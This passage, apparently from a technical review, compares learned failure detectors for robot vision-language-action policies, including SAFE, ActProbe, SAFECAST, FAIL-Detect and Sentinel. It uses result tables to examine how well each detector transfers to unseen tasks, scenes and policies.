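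Since the total never falls, longer runs tend to have higher scores. This could have spoiled the test on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, because failed runs there last longer than successful ones. *EgoOddball* found the same problem with other failure monitors. To remove the effect of run length, Gu and colleagues compared all runs of a task at the step where the shortest run ended.

The detector was trained on some tasks, then tested on new runs of those tasks (seen) and on the remaining tasks (unseen). In SimplerEnv, a simulator with two kinds of robot, each kind had its own detector.

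| Policy and tasks | Unseen tasks | Per-step version, seen | Per-step version, unseen | Recurrent version, seen | Recurrent version, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 3 of 10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 3 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| π0, LIBERO | 3 of 10 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 1 of 4 per robot | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
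| π0-FAST, real arm | 3 of 13 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

In simulation, the average AUROC fell by only 0.03 for the per-step version and 0.05 for the recurrent one. On the real arm it fell by 0.23 and 0.19, which left both versions much closer to chance than to perfect detection. The loss may be slightly overstated, because Gu and colleagues chose the detectors' settings using the same seen runs whose results they report. The loss also depended on which tasks they held out. For π0 on LIBERO, the per-step version's unseen AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.12 between splits.

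Training a network on the features helped, but simpler methods came close. Measuring whether new features were closer to those of successful or failed runs gave an average AUROC of 0.74 on unseen tasks in simulation, compared with 0.78 for the per-step version of SAFE. For π0 and π0-FAST on LIBERO, the best results on unseen tasks came from methods that measure disagreement among the policy's proposed actions and need no examples of failure.

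The alarm threshold transferred less well than the ranking. Gu and colleagues set the threshold using conformal prediction on successful runs of the seen tasks. On unseen tasks, false alarms exceeded the intended rate in three of the five settings, which is expected when scores on the new tasks are distributed differently.

For π0-FAST on LIBERO, the detector flagged 40 per cent of the failures after the first step. The robot is unlikely to have made a mistake by then, so the score probably also measures how hard the task or the starting position is for the policy. That is useful for forecasting failures, but it is different from detecting that something has already gone wrong.

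### Judging a robot by its commands

Features in a VLA's last layer combine the policy's behaviour with the appearance of the scene. In *ActProbe*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that detectors using these features therefore overfit to their training tasks. Their own detector receives only the commands the policy sends to the robot.

Most VLAs output a chunk of H future actions at once, carry out the first s of them and then compute a new chunk. The last H − s actions of the old chunk and the first H − s of the new one are plans for the same moments. ActProbe's first signal, the temporal consistency error, is the average squared difference between these two plans:

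TCEₜ = (1/((H − s)D)) × Σ ‖old plan for step t + i − new plan for step t + i‖², summed over i = 0, …, H − s − 1

D is the number of components in an action. The second signal, the action chunk magnitude, is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the numbers in the new chunk.

Suppose an arm moves along one axis, with H = 4 and s = 2, and the old chunk has movements of 2 and 2 centimetres for the next two steps. If the new chunk begins with 2 and 3, the error is (0² + 1²)/2 = 0.5. If the new chunk is (−2, −2, −1, 0), the arm reverses direction, the error is (4² + 4²)/2 = 16, and the magnitude is √(4 + 4 + 1 + 0) = 3. Repeated changes of plan raise the error, and oversized corrections raise the magnitude. OpenVLA outputs one action at a time, so ActProbe compares its consecutive actions.

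A recurrent network with about 24,000 parameters estimates the probability of failure from the two signals and the elapsed time. Like SAFE, it learns from runs labelled as successes or failures. Before each run, a language model turns the written task instruction into a list of numbers that sets the network's initial memory, so the network can treat the same movement as normal in one task and suspicious in another.

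Huang and colleagues checked how much the instruction matters on five categories of task in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen. The averages over the five categories are as follows:

| Instruction given to ActProbe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| correct | 0.77 |
| another task in the same category | 0.75 |
| none | 0.67 |
| a task in a different category | 0.57 |

The detector performed almost as well with a roughly correct instruction as with the right one, but a misleading instruction made it perform worse than it did with none. On coffee-making tasks, an instruction from another category lowered the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.40. An ambiguous instruction to a robot could therefore make its detector less accurate.

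The main comparison tests early detection, using the highest score in the first quarter of each run. The table gives the AUROC on unseen tasks. STAC-Single simplifies a method from *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). It also compares the overlapping parts of consecutive chunks but does not learn from failures.

| Policy and tasks | ActProbe | SAFE, per-step version | STAC-Single |
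|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.74 | 0.68 | not applicable |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

On unseen tasks, ActProbe leads SAFE by an average of 9.0 percentage points across four settings. The two were about equal on seen tasks in the same settings, but from seen to unseen tasks ActProbe's average fell by about two points and SAFE's by about 12. This supports the argument that commands carry over between tasks better than features do. However, a rival other than SAFE came second in some settings, and ActProbe's average lead over the best rival in each setting is only 3.8 points.

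Elapsed time could also have helped ActProbe. Where failed runs last longer than successful ones, the first quarter of a failed run has more steps and so ends later. Huang and colleagues do not describe a correction like the one Gu and colleagues used. SAFE's running total also grows with time, so the comparison may still be fair, but the figures for both could be too high.

Huang and colleagues then tested ActProbe on a real humanoid robot, having trained it on a simulated arm of a different make and set its threshold in simulation. The humanoid tried to pick up a yellow pear and a milk carton, 12 times each. A detector was right if it raised an alarm in a failed trial or raised none in a successful one. ActProbe was right in 11 of the 24 trials, SAFE in 5 and STAC-Single in 1. A coin toss would be right 12 times on average, but Huang and colleagues describe the transfer as successful because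 ActProbe did best. The other two scored so far below chance that their thresholds probably did not suit the real robot, though Huang and colleagues do not report how many trials succeeded.

They also used ActProbe while fine-tuning GR00T with reinforcement learning on one simulated task with a bottle of salad dressing. The program stopped runs that ActProbe predicted would fail and started new ones. The only reward came at the end of a successful run, so stopping a run that was going to fail lost little. The policy reached the ordinary method's final success rate with 2.9 times fewer interactions with the simulator. Some of this reduction may have come from another change, because the new method restarted a simulated robot immediately after an early success, while the ordinary method left it idle. The experiment doesn't test transfer, because the program retrained the detector from scratch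 at every training step, using the latest successes and failures on the same task.

### Training on altered scenes and instructions

A detector may also be used on a familiar task in an unfamiliar setting. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, kept SAFE's design but changed its data. They added irrelevant objects to the scene, reworded the instruction or did both, and reran the policy under each altered condition. They called these runs contrast sets and used them to train the detector and set its threshold.

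They tested the detectors under further changes, such as different lighting, clutter and starting positions. The table gives F1 for whole runs, averaged over a range of thresholds, and includes a rule that predicts failure every time:

| Policy | SAFE | SAFECAST | Always predict failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| π0, real arm | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
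| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The contrast sets helped in all four settings, most of all with π0 on the real arm. Even there, SAFECAST had a lower F1 than the rule that always predicts failure. That rule would be useless because it would stop every run, but it gets a high F1 when most runs fail.

Rajaprakash and colleagues also report gains in area under the curve, which were statistically significant in three of the four settings. They computed the area only over the thresholds they tried, so a value below 0.5 is not necessarily worse than chance, and the figures are not comparable with those of Gu and colleagues. A detector trained in simulation and calibrated on real contrast sets had an area of 0.41 and an F1 of 0.52, compared with 0.23 and 0.48 for one that used only real data. Simulation can therefore supply much of the training data, but setting the threshold still requires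 runs on the real robot.

Using every alteration the researchers had devised generally gave worse results than using only extra objects and rewordings. The researchers also warn that the detector may do poorly if the robot meets a change unlike those in the contrast sets. An engineer therefore has to guess which changes are likely, as with the example faults that assumption E is meant to make unnecessary. Some of the real tests included new tasks, but there is no separate result for them, so the gains are mainly for familiar skills in altered scenes.

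### Learning from successful runs alone

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which needs no examples of failure. Xu and colleagues built a separate detector for each task, so their experiments concern level 2. Their best score comes from a network that learns to transform observations from successful runs into numbers with a Gaussian distribution. The score is the sum of the squares of these numbers, which tend to be further from zero when an observation is unfamiliar. The alarm threshold is calculated from successful runs and varies over the run.

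In simulation, Xu and colleagues raised the camera by ten centimetres partway through a run, and thresholds from undisturbed runs still worked well. With the best score for each case, balanced accuracy was about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent on a real two-armed robot.

The real robot was more sensitive to changes. For a towel-folding task, the experimenters crumpled the red towel and put a blue spatula beside it. For a spill-cleaning task, they replaced the usual white or grey towel with a green one. With thresholds set from ordinary runs, most of the detectors flagged most of the runs, and some flagged almost all of the successful ones. Even when the robot succeeded in the changed conditions, it often moved slowly or jerkily, which raised the anomaly scores. Thresholds set from successful runs in the changed conditions worked better, but engineers can only collect those runs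 after the change.

The robot and the skill were the same in both conditions, so a change as small as the colour of a towel was enough to break assumption E. Carrying a threshold over to a different task involves a larger change. Gu and colleagues adapted the same kind of score to multitask policies and also trained it on failures, but its AUROC still fell from 0.80 on seen tasks to 0.71 on unseen ones in simulation, and from 0.64 to 0.52 on the real arm.

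### Erratic robots and stuck robots

Agia and colleagues proposed a monitor called Sentinel, which divides failures into two groups. In an erratic failure, the policy keeps changing its plan, as when a robot jitters between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right. In the other group, the policy acts consistently but makes no progress. It may stall, drift away or put an object in the wrong place.

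The full version of STAC detects erratic failures. At each step, it draws a batch of possible chunks from the policy and measures how far their distribution has moved since the previous step. It compares distributions because a good policy may have two reasonable plans, so two single samples could differ by chance. STAC adds up these distances over the run and raises an alarm when the sum passes a limit set from successful runs of the task. In Xu and colleagues' tests, a batch of 256 chunks took 1.45 seconds per step, which was too slow for their real robot.

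Sentinel cannot detect a lack of progress from consistency, so for this it uses a vision-language model, a general-purpose model that answers questions about images. The model receives a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and outputs whether the robot is failing. GPT-4o, one of the models tested, took 14 seconds on average to reply. Agia and colleagues considered this acceptable because a stalled robot is less urgent than one about to knock something over.

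*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* tests Sentinel, which combines STAC with a vision-language model. On failures that mainly involved lack of progress, STAC alone detected 44 per cent and Sentinel detected 93 per cent, but Sentinel's false-alarm rate was seven percentage points higher. On a real robot that pushed a chair into place, Sentinel detected all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. The vision-language model needed video. In a simulated task where two robots closed a box, it classified every run as a failure when given only a single image.

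The box task also shows that a detector can raise false alarms when it treats unfamiliar situations as failures. The policy succeeded in 41 per cent of runs with box sizes that were absent from the demonstrations. A detector that compared the policy's encoded observations with familiar ones flagged all of these successful runs, while STAC flagged 7 per cent of them. Assumption D therefore failed for the first detector, as it did for the harmless blackouts in Pong.

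*VLA-FAIL* (2026) finds a similar division with two other signals. One works well when the robot makes rapid, jerky movements, and the other when it keeps retrying the same action. Only the two combined were reliable across tasks, so a signal chosen for its results on one task could easily be the wrong one for the next.

### What the detectors have to be told

SAFE, ActProbe and SAFECAST learn from labelled failures. ActProbe and Sentinel's vision-language model receive a description of the task. Both kinds of input give the detector information about what counts as failure, so none of these four detectors fully meets level 1, the requirement that the score use no task knowledge. FAIL-Detect comes closer to meeting level 1, but it needs a new detector for every task and sometimes new thresholds for a new scene.

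In return, assumption D is much easier to satisfy. Training a detector to predict failure can teach it to ignore a harmless green towel, whereas prediction error and distance from familiar data don't depend on whether the towel is harmless. A task description could in principle also help with the CoinRun agent, because a vision-language model prompted to check for the coin might detect that the agent had left it behind.

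However, labels take a lot of work to collect. For their real-robot test, Gu and colleagues collected 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, or 780 runs. Deliberately collecting failures is even harder when they can break the robot. The labels also cover only the kinds of failure that occurred during recording.

Fine-tuning a model to detect robot failures can even make it less general. *FailBench* (2026) compares vision-language models as judges of robot runs from several sources. Every model fine-tuned for robot failures did worse than all the general-purpose models except the smallest. Five of the fine-tuned models could be compared directly with the models they were built from, and all five did worse, probably because they had learned how failures look in one collection. For a new task, a general-purpose model with a good description may therefore be a better choice than a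 model fine-tuned on labelled examples from elsewhere.

### How new the unseen tasks are

In Gu and colleagues' tests on LIBERO, the unseen tasks were new only to the detector. The policy's developers had fine-tuned it on the same benchmark, so the detector's features came from a policy already trained on those tasks. In SimplerEnv, one robot's tasks were to move an object near another, open a drawer, close a drawer and put an apple in a drawer. If closing the drawer was the unseen task, the detector had already been trained on opening it.

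The loss of AUROC was by far the largest on the real arm. Its 13 tasks included pressing a button, closing a door, putting a ball in a bowl and unfolding a cloth, and nobody had fine-tuned the policy for them. Gu and colleagues suspect that failures on such different tasks have little in common. The results fit this explanation, since the real arm had the most varied tasks. But the lack of fine-tuning could also have contributed, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

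There is some evidence that ActProbe transfers between skills. Huang and colleagues trained it only on pick-and-place tasks in RoboCasa and tested it on five tasks, one from each category, including opening and closing things and turning appliances on or off. When trained on all the pick-and-place tasks, it reached an average AUROC of 0.86 on the test tasks. That is higher than its early-detection average on RoboCasa tasks seen in training, so the five test tasks may have been easier than most.

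Transferring a detector to a new policy can be as difficult as transferring it to a new task. When Huang and colleagues trained ActProbe on runs of GR00T and tested it on π0.5 in the same simulated kitchen, its AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.70, depending on the category. *Foresight* (2026), whose detector uses the hidden states of a world model, reports 0.64 for a detector trained on π0-FAST and tested on OpenVLA. It also gives an example of how such transfer can go wrong. When told to pick up a toy lion and then a banana, some policies miss the lion and fail, while π0.5 may pick up the banana and then go back for the lion. A detector trained on the weaker policies may mistake this recovery for a failure. SAFE has a more basic problem because different policies have different features, so Gu and colleagues had to train a separate detector for each robot in SimplerEnv, where the two robots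 used separately trained versions of the policy.

The gap remains in more recent work. *ReAP* (2026) tests a detector that does not depend on the policy's internal features, and finds that it performs similarly to other detectors on unseen tasks. The detector has a modest lead over the strongest alternatives, and the paper attributes the lead's small size partly to visual and interaction patterns that remain specific to each task.

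The tests of SAFE and ActProbe on unseen tasks also leave out the faults that earlier detectors were built to find, such as a joint losing power or a sensor reading arriving late, so all the failures come from the policy itself. PEDM might detect a weakened elbow before the robot dropped anything, whereas a detector trained on dropped objects might react only afterwards. ActProbe's trials on the humanoid changed the robot and the scene at once, but the robot still had to pick up an object, and the detector had trained on many such tasks.
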